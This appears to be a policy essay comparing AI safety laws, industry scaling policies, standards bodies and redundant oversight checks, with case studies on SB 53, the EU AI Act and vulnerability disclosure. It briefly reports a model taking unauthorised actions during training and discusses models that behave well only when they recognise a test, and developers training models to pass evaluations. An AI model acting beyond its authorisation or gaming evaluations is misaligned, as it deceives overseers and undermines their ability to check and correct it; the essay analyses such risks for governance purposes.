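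Caroli and Mehta argue that the texts are so alike because the rules evolved together, with the same people and companies taking part everywhere. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then helped to lead the drafting of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, was vice chair of another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report that led to SB 53. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied or advised in each place. Hardly anyone from Africa, Latin America or other poorer regions took part. Caroli and Mehta doubt the familiar explanation of a "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because the European market is too large to ignore. The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, before the EU had settled its own rules for these models.

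This account fits the timing and the people involved, but it shows only that the same people were present, not that they persuaded anyone. Industry opposition may be a second cause, since provisions that companies strongly opposed tended to disappear, wherever they came from. The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down was lost when SB 1047 failed. New York's legislators removed an early ban on releasing high-risk models, and both New York and California dropped compulsory outside evaluation. If bills lose the provisions companies resist, they will come to resemble what companies already do, even if their authors never meet.

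### When the company rewrites the policy

A law that enforces a company's own policy has a weakness, because the company can change the policy. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

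Anthropic's policy shows how much a company can change its commitments. On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped the central promise of its original scaling policy. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risks of its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it could not. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the steps Anthropic will take on its own from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone.

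Anthropic gave the familiar reason that if a careful company pauses, less careful ones set the pace of AI development. It added that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. For its most capable models, an outside reviewer must comment publicly on the report if the published version leaves out important information. Anthropic also kept two narrower promises to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model if the company clearly leads the field and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold one back if all its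 competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and that Anthropic has removed the promise for those occasions. The remaining promises may seldom apply, because Anthropic decides whether it has a clear lead, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The defence is that a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong measure, since nobody in 2023 could foresee which protections would matter three years later. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise its policy if competitors did not adopt similar commitments. This is a reasonable defence of the revision, but it also means that the original promise was weaker than many readers had supposed.

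SB 53 did not prevent this, because California doesn't enforce the scaling policy. Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. It said at the time that the scaling policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. It also wrote that SB 53 would ensure companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly".

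Had the promise to pause been in the compliance framework, the law would have required Anthropic to publish the new text and its reasons, which it did in February anyway. The company's own rules are stricter than the law on timing, since they require it to publish a new version of the scaling policy by the day it takes effect. Anthropic is free to revise the policy and does so often. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February.

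In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has shown it will write one document for the law and another "for real". However, Anthropic would probably write a more timid scaling policy if it risked a fine for every sentence. The drawback of keeping the documents separate is that no court can enforce Anthropic's most ambitious commitments.

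SB 53 has some force between revisions of a developer's compliance framework. A developer that ignores its framework for a month and then rewrites it to match what it did has still broken the law. Developers also can't legally claim to be following a framework they have dropped. But the fine is too small to deter a company with billions in revenue if keeping its promise would delay a valuable product.

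### New promises, and a pause nobody required

Companies went back to making voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page text, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the whole system.

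The Accord has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for companies as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) noted that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method.

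Yet the Accord's signatories agreed to outside evaluation and to regular meetings to develop common standards, neither of which SB 53 requires. California's legislators removed independent audits from their bill in response to opponents, but a year later Google and Meta accepted outside evaluation voluntarily. Companies may object less to a duty when nobody can fine them for neglecting it. The text of the Accord leaves open the possibility that governments will later put its measures into law, as California did with safety frameworks.

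Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic went further on its own and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the pause will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work wasn't ready. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will not use that model to develop later ones, except for safety work.

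The pause followed smaller ones. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported in September that the company had interrupted some training and some cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI had paused work as well. Anthropic paused more than once in the year it gave up its promise to do so. This counts against critics who expected it never to pause without a binding promise, and against the company's own fear that a careful developer would lose too much by pausing. But a six-week delay is only a limited test of either view. Nobody outside the company could have ordered the pause or can prevent Anthropic from ending it.

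Amodei wants the law to change that. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed five principles for legislation.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as well as before release |
| Testing and auditing | Independent tests, with government power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
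| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts inside the company with access close to an employee's |
| A speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor |
| Pacing | Government power to stop training or release when a model's protections don't match its abilities |

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and train better models with less and less human involvement. Amodei believes a cycle with no humans in it would be dangerous, and that a wait would give researchers time to study each model first. The law would require a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying out.

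These principles would change the legal mechanism as well as the amount of regulation. Under SB 53, a company decides what is safe enough and the state checks that it keeps its commitments, whereas under Amodei's second and fifth principles a public authority would decide. Anthropic argued in 2025 for a law based mainly on transparency, so its position has moved a long way in a year. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already reported in June that Amodei wanted compulsory testing.

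In one of the first responses, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the proposal depends entirely on the regulator and has no safeguard against a bad one. Freedom Bunker reported that he also warned that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let established companies keep out new competitors. The proposal applies only to developers at or near the frontier, which answers part of this complaint, but the rules would apply to a new company as soon as it caught up.

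Others thought the plan asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but asks who would judge the risk assessments, because a company could easily meet the formal requirements without seriously assessing the risks. SB 53 has the same problem, and Amodei's plan solves it only if the authority that can block models has enough experts to recognize a poor assessment.

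### Does copying industry practice raise the standard or freeze it?

There is good evidence that putting safety policies into law can freeze them. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect": once California had settled on SB 53, the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards the same text. That text was already a compromise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They had also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them. Meanwhile, the 10^26 computation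 threshold stays fixed as developers get more ability out of less computation.

The argument that the laws raise the standard depends on their effect on the companies that were doing the least. Before 2026, a developer that published no framework harmed only its reputation. A large developer covered by SB 53 now has to publish one and follow it. But the law misses some of the worst cases. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and failed to publish frameworks, and California can require them to publish one only if they pass both of its thresholds. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover them.

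So far, the laws have added very little to what the leading companies were already doing. SB 53 requires documents they already produced, and the strongest steps of 2026 were voluntary. In April Anthropic gave only a limited group of organisations access to its Mythos model, because it was so good at finding security flaws. Caroli and Mehta observe that this kept to the Seoul commitments, whose signatories pledged to hold back models with unacceptable risks, and that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do it. The June export order against Fable 5 also cut off foreigners' access to Mythos, but export controls were not designed to judge whether a model is safe.

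The laws have not held the leading companies back either. SB 53 sets a minimum and leaves developers free to do more. Anthropic loosened its scaling policy and later tightened its practice in the same year, and the law prevented neither change. A state can also improve a law when it copies it. Illinois kept the compulsory outside evaluation that California and New York had dropped, although CSIS warns that legal duties for evaluators could drive away the small independent groups that do much of this work.

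The rules stay the same mainly because legislators find it easier to pass a text that companies have already accepted than to negotiate a stronger one. The next law to copy that text may be federal. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act with the same core measures as the state laws. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years, so other states could not follow Illinois.

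## What does consistency gain, and what does it cost?

California's SB 53 links company policies to law. People who want more such links, or a single set of rules, make four claims for consistency. They say it lets people know what others expect of them, spares companies from repeating the same tests, closes gaps, and gives voluntary rules legal force while adding their detail to the law. These benefits require different degrees of consistency, so a person can accept one claim and reject another.

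### Four claims for consistency

A company that builds hiring software has to find out what "fair" means before it can make the software fair. Agarwal and Nene point out that a law may require a fairness assessment without naming a method, and assessors then judge similar systems differently. Many documents define fairness, and their number is not a problem in itself. Schiff, who worries about the burden of so many AI standards, also cites a 2010 study that found more than 250 technical standards behind a single laptop. Engineers can cope with hundreds of standards if each covers a different part, but they have trouble when several documents define the same thing differently. Clarity therefore requires rules that are compatible and clearly divided by subject, but not identical.

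The objection to repeated tests is mostly about money. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that one country may class an AI system as low risk and another as high risk, so its developer pays for overlapping assessments, which small companies can least afford. They propose a machine-readable label that reports a system's bias, energy use and data sources in a common format. Each government could then judge the same information against its own limits, so the laws could stay different.

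The EU has tried something similar among its own laws. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law, sets security requirements for products with digital parts. Under the amending regulation adopted in July 2026, a high-risk AI system that meets those requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements where the two overlap. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify cases where the EU's product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and limit the duplicated duties.

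Gaps between rules matter because companies can use them. A company can move an activity to wherever the rules are weakest, which is called regulatory arbitrage, or do something similar by choosing the easiest of several certificates. Schiff suspects that auditors may drift towards simpler standards too. A gap can also open by accident when lawmakers move a subject from one law to another. In 2026 the EU took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and put it under a separate law on machines. To avoid a gap, it required matching safety rules to apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products begin.

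Of the four claims, this one most strongly supports identical rules, since any difference in strictness gives somebody a reason to seek out the most lenient ones. But identical rules can all be weak, and the machinery rules will close the gap by giving equal protection in different words.

The last claim, that law and voluntary rules complete each other, has a well-known precedent. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep personal data secure but leaves them to work out how. Many used ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, to turn that duty into access controls, records and audits. Wasi and colleagues conclude from this that laws should define acceptable behaviour and standards should specify how a company demonstrates it.

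They also explain why the lesson only partly applies to AI. ISO 27001, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's procedures, but an AI model may respond to an unfamiliar prompt in a way that nobody saw during certification. They also warn that large companies can capture a standard and make it too expensive for smaller ones to follow. Both problems get worse once a law relies on the standard, because an outdated or biased document then has legal weight.

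### A link that worked: reporting software flaws

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells a software maker privately about a security flaw and gives it time to release a fix before publishing the details. In the 1990s researchers disagreed about whether to wait at all. Some published everything at once because companies often ignored private reports. Companies preferred silence, which protected their reputation but left customers exposed. The compromise was a deadline. The researcher keeps quiet until then, and the company knows the details will be published afterwards.

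| Date | Step | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy publishes a policy that gives companies five working days to respond; the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for security reports, adopts a 45-day deadline for publication | Community norm, partly written down |
| 2002 | Two researchers propose a common procedure to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which considers the subject outside its remit | Failed attempt at a standard |
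| 2014 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 29147, on receiving reports of flaws and telling users about fixes; Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, adopts a 90-day deadline | Standard and norm |
| 2018 | ISO and IEC revise ISO/IEC 29147 | Standard |
| 2022 | The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires each member state to appoint a coordinator for disclosure; its preamble points to ISO/IEC 29147 | Law |
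| 2024 | The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to have a coordinated disclosure policy and enforce it | Law |
| September 2026 | Makers must begin reporting flaws that attackers are already using | Law |
| December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies | Law |

The three levels now do different jobs. Researchers decide how long to wait before publishing, the standard describes how a company should handle a report, and the law requires companies that never cared about the norm to open a channel for reports. The national coordinators help researchers find the right company and can negotiate the timing when the two sides disagree. Neither EU law specifies how many days researchers should wait.

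Some evidence suggests that the deadlines work. In 2022 Project Zero published figures on 376 flaws it reported under its 90-day rule over the previous three years. Companies had fixed 93% of them, and the average time to a fix had fallen from about 80 days to 52. These were mostly large companies dealing with a team at Google, so smaller firms may do worse, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the deadline. But a company that would have ignored a private report in 1999 now has a reason to answer it.

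Community norms and laws still conflict in places. People who find a security weakness are expected to report it, but breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, even if the intruder means to report the weakness. In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a company's database while he investigated a fault, although the company had learned of the weakness through him. EU law lets each member state decide whether to protect people in his position.

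The Cyber Resilience Act created another conflict. The norm is to tell as few people as possible about a flaw before the fix is ready, but a maker must now warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using one, even if no fix exists. Dozens of security experts objected in 2023 that governments would build up a store of unfixed flaws, which spies or thieves might want. Legislators kept the duty but allowed authorities to delay passing on the details in exceptional cases. The objection is still reasonable, though the duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows.

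AI puts more strain on the arrangement, because the norm developed when people found flaws one at a time. Part of the strain comes from worthless reports. The volunteers who maintain curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026, after receiving a stream of false reports written by AI.

Large numbers of real flaws are harder to deal with. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it wrote that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Suppose a small team of volunteers can check and fix five flaws a month. If an AI system reports 200 at once, the team will have fixed about 15 when a 90-day deadline expires. Publishing the other 185 would give attackers a list of unpatched flaws, while keeping them secret would leave users unaware that they are exposed.

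A longer deadline doesn't solve this. Waiting is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, and an attacker with a similar model may find it the same week. Releasing a fix has also become riskier, because an attacker can use a model to compare the old and new code, identify the flaw, and attack everyone who hasn't updated. AI can also help maintainers check reports and write fixes, but somebody still has to approve each change and users have to install it.

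The community can adjust to this faster than a legislature could. People who use AI to find flaws can verify them, send the worst ones first and attach a proposed fix. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without giving the details. It needed nobody's permission, but if the EU had written 90 days into the Cyber Resilience Act, changing the figure would take a new act of Parliament and Council. The law does little for the volunteers, however. It largely exempts people who write free software outside any business, and a duty to have a policy would not give them more time.

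This case supports linked rules. Merely compatible rules would have left careless companies alone, and identical rules would have written into law a deadline that AI has made doubtful. It also helped that the norm had held up through two decades of argument before the EU relied on it.

### A link that became a bottleneck: the AI Act's high-risk rules

For high-risk systems, the EU linked its AI law to standards that did not yet exist. The law follows a method the EU has used for many product laws since 1985. Parliament and the member states' governments set broad "essential requirements", and private standards bodies work out the technical detail. The European Commission described how this method works in a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman.

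1. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard on particular requirements.
2. A technical committee drafts it. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and against its own request.
4. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, and the document becomes a harmonised standard.
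5. Companies that follow the standard can then rely on the presumption of conformity, the lawyers' term for presumed compliance, but only for the requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. For example, the AI Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. Without a harmonised standard, the company has to convince the authorities that its own procedures are good enough. If a standard exists, the company can show that it followed it, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why. Companies may still ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but few will, because that is harder.

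The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee began writing them for a law that legislators were still changing. It missed its August 2025 deadline, which had already been extended. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the original deadline as April.

In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on drafts that did well in public comment and keeping the comments for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. An objection might now go unanswered until after the document has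 gained legal effect.

The shortcut produced one finished standard within a year. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, which covers a company's quality management procedures, on 12 July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, about 41 months after the Commission's request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards, on subjects such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, were still unfinished in October.

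By then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that they start once it found that the standards and other support were ready, or by fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept the fixed dates but dropped the readiness condition. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main requirements would have started to apply.

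| Type of high-risk system | Example | Original date | Date adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for a sensitive purpose that the Act lists | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a product that other EU safety laws cover | AI that controls a safety function in a lift | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Late standards were only one cause. Legislators also blamed member states that had been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late, but these were not ready either. Still, companies would not have been expected to rely so heavily on standards if the law had contained more detail.

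Because of the delay, a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in early 2027 will have fewer protections than the legislators of 2024 intended. Some of this loss will last, because a system already on the market when the rules take effect can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change. Companies that prepared for August 2026 also paid for work that their slower competitors could put off. Defenders of the delay argue that enforcing vague requirements without standards would have led to different interpretations in different countries, and that small firms would have struggled most. They may be right, but that means the law depended heavily on the committee.

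The rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, applied on schedule in August 2025, supported by a voluntary code of practice that carries no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for such models. This looser link between law and standards gave companies less legal certainty, but it meant that a late standards committee could not delay the law. Compliance was also easier to organise because the rules covered a handful of large developers, whereas thousands of firms may sell high-risk systems.

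### Who decides what fairness requires?

Besides speed, critics of harmonised standards object that committees have to make political choices. Standards bodies usually deal with matters such as the strength of a cable, but filling in the details of the AI Act also involves deciding how to protect fundamental rights.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A program that identifies qualified people perfectly will select 50 men and 30 women. It passes a standard that defines bias as a difference in error rates, because it makes no errors for either group, but it may fail one that defines bias as a difference in selection rates. The choice between these standards depends on whether employers should have to compensate for unequal schooling, and engineers have no special authority to settle that.

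Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in Brussels, took this objection to the ombudsman in July 2025. It complained that the public could not find out who sat on the committee, whom they represented or what they had said in meetings, and that big technology companies dominated the work. It relied on two judgments of the EU's highest court. In 2016, in a dispute over building material in Ireland, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024, it ruled that the public interest required access to certain standards on toy safety. The group argued that if harmonised standards are law, the rules on openness in lawmaking should apply to them.

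The Commission replied that elected and public bodies stay in control at the start and end of the process. Legislators set the requirements, and no standard gains legal effect until the Commission has approved it. Seven Commission officials attend the committee as observers, without a vote. The standards bodies must report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. After publication, Parliament or a member state can file a formal objection, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference to the standard. Consumers were also involved. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, which represents them in European standard-setting, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

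The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November and found no maladministration. Two days later, the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Both decisions seem justified. The Commission reviews the standards, but says it can't interfere with their technical content as long as the procedure and the legal requirements are respected. It can accept a text or refuse it, and refusing means another delay. In August 2025 it told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, which makes it hard to judge whether an industry has captured the committee.

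The reply is convincing for questions such as how to keep records or test a system's accuracy, where experts know more than legislators and mistakes are easy to correct. It is much weaker for questions such as which kind of bias is unlawful. Legislators could answer those in the statute, or at least choose between the possible answers, and leave the measurement to the committee. For both kinds of question, publishing the committee members' employers and the minutes would be an easy improvement.

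Experience with the AI Act therefore supports linking the rules, provided that the law can work without the standard and that following the standard makes it easier for a company to comply. The 2026 regulation formally meets the first condition because its dates are fixed, but the original dates were also fixed and were still postponed. If the remaining standards are late again, the EU will have to choose in 2027 between enforcing the requirements without them and postponing the law a second time.

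## What does independence gain, and what does it cost?

The EU's rules for high-risk systems are late partly because the law relied on a committee to write the standards. People who favour independent levels argue from cases like this that if different people write the norms, the standards and the laws, a delay or mistake by one group need not spread to the others. But independence duplicates some work, and every group may leave the same problem to the others.

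### What Elinor Ostrom found

Much of this argument goes back to Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. As Ostrom (2010) recalled in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, many scholars of the 1950s thought that American and European cities were badly run because each had so many governments, and they usually recommended merging them. In 1961 her husband, Vincent Ostrom, and two colleagues called having many governments in one city "polycentric" and asked whether it was really chaotic.

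In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments of different sizes that served similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area. They never found a large department that gave residents better direct service than the smaller ones. In a further study of 80 metropolitan areas, they found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. Areas tended to be more efficient when they had many departments for everyday police work but only a few providers of shared services, such as radio communication and crime laboratories.

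She also studied resources that people share, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Standard theory predicted that users would take too much unless an outside authority stopped them. In Nepal, Ostrom's team compared irrigation systems run by farmers with systems run by the government, eventually collecting data on 229 systems. The farmers' systems generally grew more rice, shared the water more fairly and stayed in better repair. Ostrom gave up trying to identify the particular rules that made groups succeed, because the rules differed too much from place to place. But the successful groups had several things in common: members helped to make the rules and watched one another, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and governments recognised the group's right to govern itself.

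The 1961 definition describes "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other", but these centers work as a system only to the extent that they take one another into account, by competing, making agreements or using a common way to settle disputes.

The lesson from irrigation applies less well to AI. Farmers depend on the canal they share and can see when a neighbour takes too much water. An AI company bears little of the loss when fraudsters use its model, and competitors can't see most of what it does. The police studies are also more about the size of organisations than the choice between norms, standards and laws, because every department was a public body enforcing the law.

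Climate change is a closer parallel, since much of the harm falls on strangers. Ostrom argued that cities, states and companies should cut emissions without waiting for an enforceable global treaty, and should learn from one another's attempts. By 2010 the mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged cuts, and ten eastern states were auctioning emissions permits to power companies. She conceded that such efforts had not yet reduced global emissions by much, and discussed five ways they could go wrong, each of which has a counterpart in AI.

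| Problem | Ostrom's example from climate policy | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Factories move production to countries with looser rules | A developer releases a model where the rules are weakest |
| Inconsistent policies | A firm can sell a cleaner technology only where local policy suits it | A developer has to build different versions for different markets |
| Inadequate certification | For most of 93 randomly chosen projects, the consultants who checked them lacked the necessary knowledge | Auditors certify systems they don't understand |
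| Gaming | Some firms appeared to make a harmful gas mainly to earn credits for destroying it | A developer trains a model to pass the test, without making it safer |
| Free riding | Some governments and firms let emissions grow while others pay for cuts | A company relies on its competitors' safety research and does none |

Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues observe in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* that people often assume polycentric governance is effective, and they identify critical gaps in the evidence.

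### Experiments, capture and single failures

Several authorities can try different rules at once, so they should find out sooner what works, according to *From Firms to Computation* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the loss of such experiments as one drawback of international coordination. The same reasoning applies when community norms, ethical standards and laws are set separately. NeurIPS, for example, could replace its impact statements with a checklist after one year because it needed nobody else's agreement.

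Early mistakes in a law tend to last longer. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, gives the example of America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse. The US Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. But we learn from an experiment only if somebody measures its effects, and the studies of NeurIPS did not.

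Independence may also protect against capture, in which a rule-maker comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. *From Firms to Computation* argues that manipulation is harder when several bodies can each block a decision. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes dividing power over AI in a similar way, modelled on the constitutional separation of powers.

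With a single body, by contrast, lobbyists have only one institution to win over. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, cite the World Health Organization, whose critics accused it of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having several bodies protects against this only if each one can block a company. If a company needs approval from only one of them, it has to win over only the weakest.

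The third advantage is that when one safeguard fails, the others remain. Cihon and colleagues point out that a network of institutions collapses only if all its members fail at once. Laws can disappear quickly when a government changes. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced models, and Chesterman notes that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Companies' safety frameworks stayed in place because they did not depend on that rule.

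### The arithmetic of overlapping checks

Suppose companies want to release 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Each company tests its own models. The tests miss 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly block 10% of the harmless ones. A regulator then runs its own test with the same error rates, and a model must pass both tests.

The number of dangerous models released depends on how often the two tests make the same mistakes. The companies' tests let 20 dangerous models through. If the errors are independent, the regulator's test misses 20% of those models, so four are released. If it misses half of them, ten are released. If the regulator copies the companies' test, all 20 are released.

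Independent tests also block more harmless models. A harmless model with a 90% chance of passing each of two independent tests has an 81% chance of passing both (0.9 × 0.9), so together the tests block 19% of harmless models.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models released, of 100 | Harmless models blocked, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's test only | 20 (20%) | 90 (10%) |
| Both tests required, independent errors | 4 (4%) | 171 (19%) |
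| Both tests required, half of errors shared | 10 (10%) | 135 (15%) |
| Both tests required, regulator copies the company | 20 (20%) | 90 (10%) |
| Either test is enough, independent errors | 36 (36%) | 9 (1%) |

The classic argument for duplication in government rests on improvements like the one from 20 to four. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes the political scientist Martin Landau, who wrote that reliability requires "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". A third independent test would reduce the four to fewer than one.

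But independent errors are hard to achieve. Nuclear engineers have calculated that the backup channels of a typical power plant's protection system are far more likely to fail together from a common cause than from separate faults. AI rules also have common causes of failure, since many of the same researchers and companies helped draft the Californian and European rules. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may mislead every company, standards body and government that uses that kind of test.

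California's SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, which is close to the copying row of the table. A regulator would add more by using a different method from the company's. For example, if the company tests a model before release, the regulator could examine records of what the model did after release.

Whether to add another check depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. In the example, the regulator's independent test stops 16 more dangerous models and blocks 81 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if one dangerous release does more than about five times as much damage as one needless block. A third test would stop about three more dangerous models and block about 73 more harmless ones, so the damage would have to be about 23 times as great. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would easily do enough damage to justify both tests, but one that sometimes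 produces an offensive joke may not do enough to justify either.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general theory. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* they compared hierarchies, where a project needs every reviewer's approval, with "polyarchies", where any one reviewer can approve it. Polyarchies accept more bad projects, while hierarchies reject more good ones. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) they proposed choosing between the two by looking at the projects on which two reviewers would disagree. If those projects are worth accepting on average, requiring a second approval is pointless. In the example above, the tests give conflicting results for 162 harmless models and 32 dangerous ones, the same ratio of about five to one.

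The polyarchy in the last row of the table lets through more dangerous models than a single test does. Adding rule-makers therefore makes people safer only if a developer has to satisfy all of them. A company that cares about its reputation and wants a certificate has to satisfy norms, standards and laws. A company that cares about neither has to satisfy only the law, however many other rules exist.

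### One institution or several

Cihon and colleagues asked whether the world needs a single organisation for AI or can manage with many. They studied the history of trade, environmental and security agreements and identified six considerations.

| Consideration | Which side it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them |
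| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements have made countries pay for separate meetings, reports and staff |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months; the trade talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 |
| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
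| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but only after decades |

All six examples concern organisations of states, and they don't apply equally well to norms, standards and laws.

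The concerns about slowness and brittleness carry over best. A large institution takes a long time to set up, and the stability that gives it authority can stop it from adapting. Cihon and colleagues mention the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules and who takes part. A single text for community norms, ethical standards and laws would have similar problems. Cihon and colleagues note that designers can reduce brittleness by scheduling renegotiations or adding sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless it is renewed. An identical rule at all three levels would be less dangerous if it had to be renewed every two years.

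The trade-off between breadth and depth also applies here, and separate levels help manage it. An agreement that everyone must join tends to be weak, while a strict one attracts few members. A state that wants both breadth and depth can set modest legal duties for everyone and leave stricter commitments to voluntary standards. Anthropic's scaling policy, for instance, goes further than SB 53. But these stricter commitments last only as long as the volunteers want to keep them.

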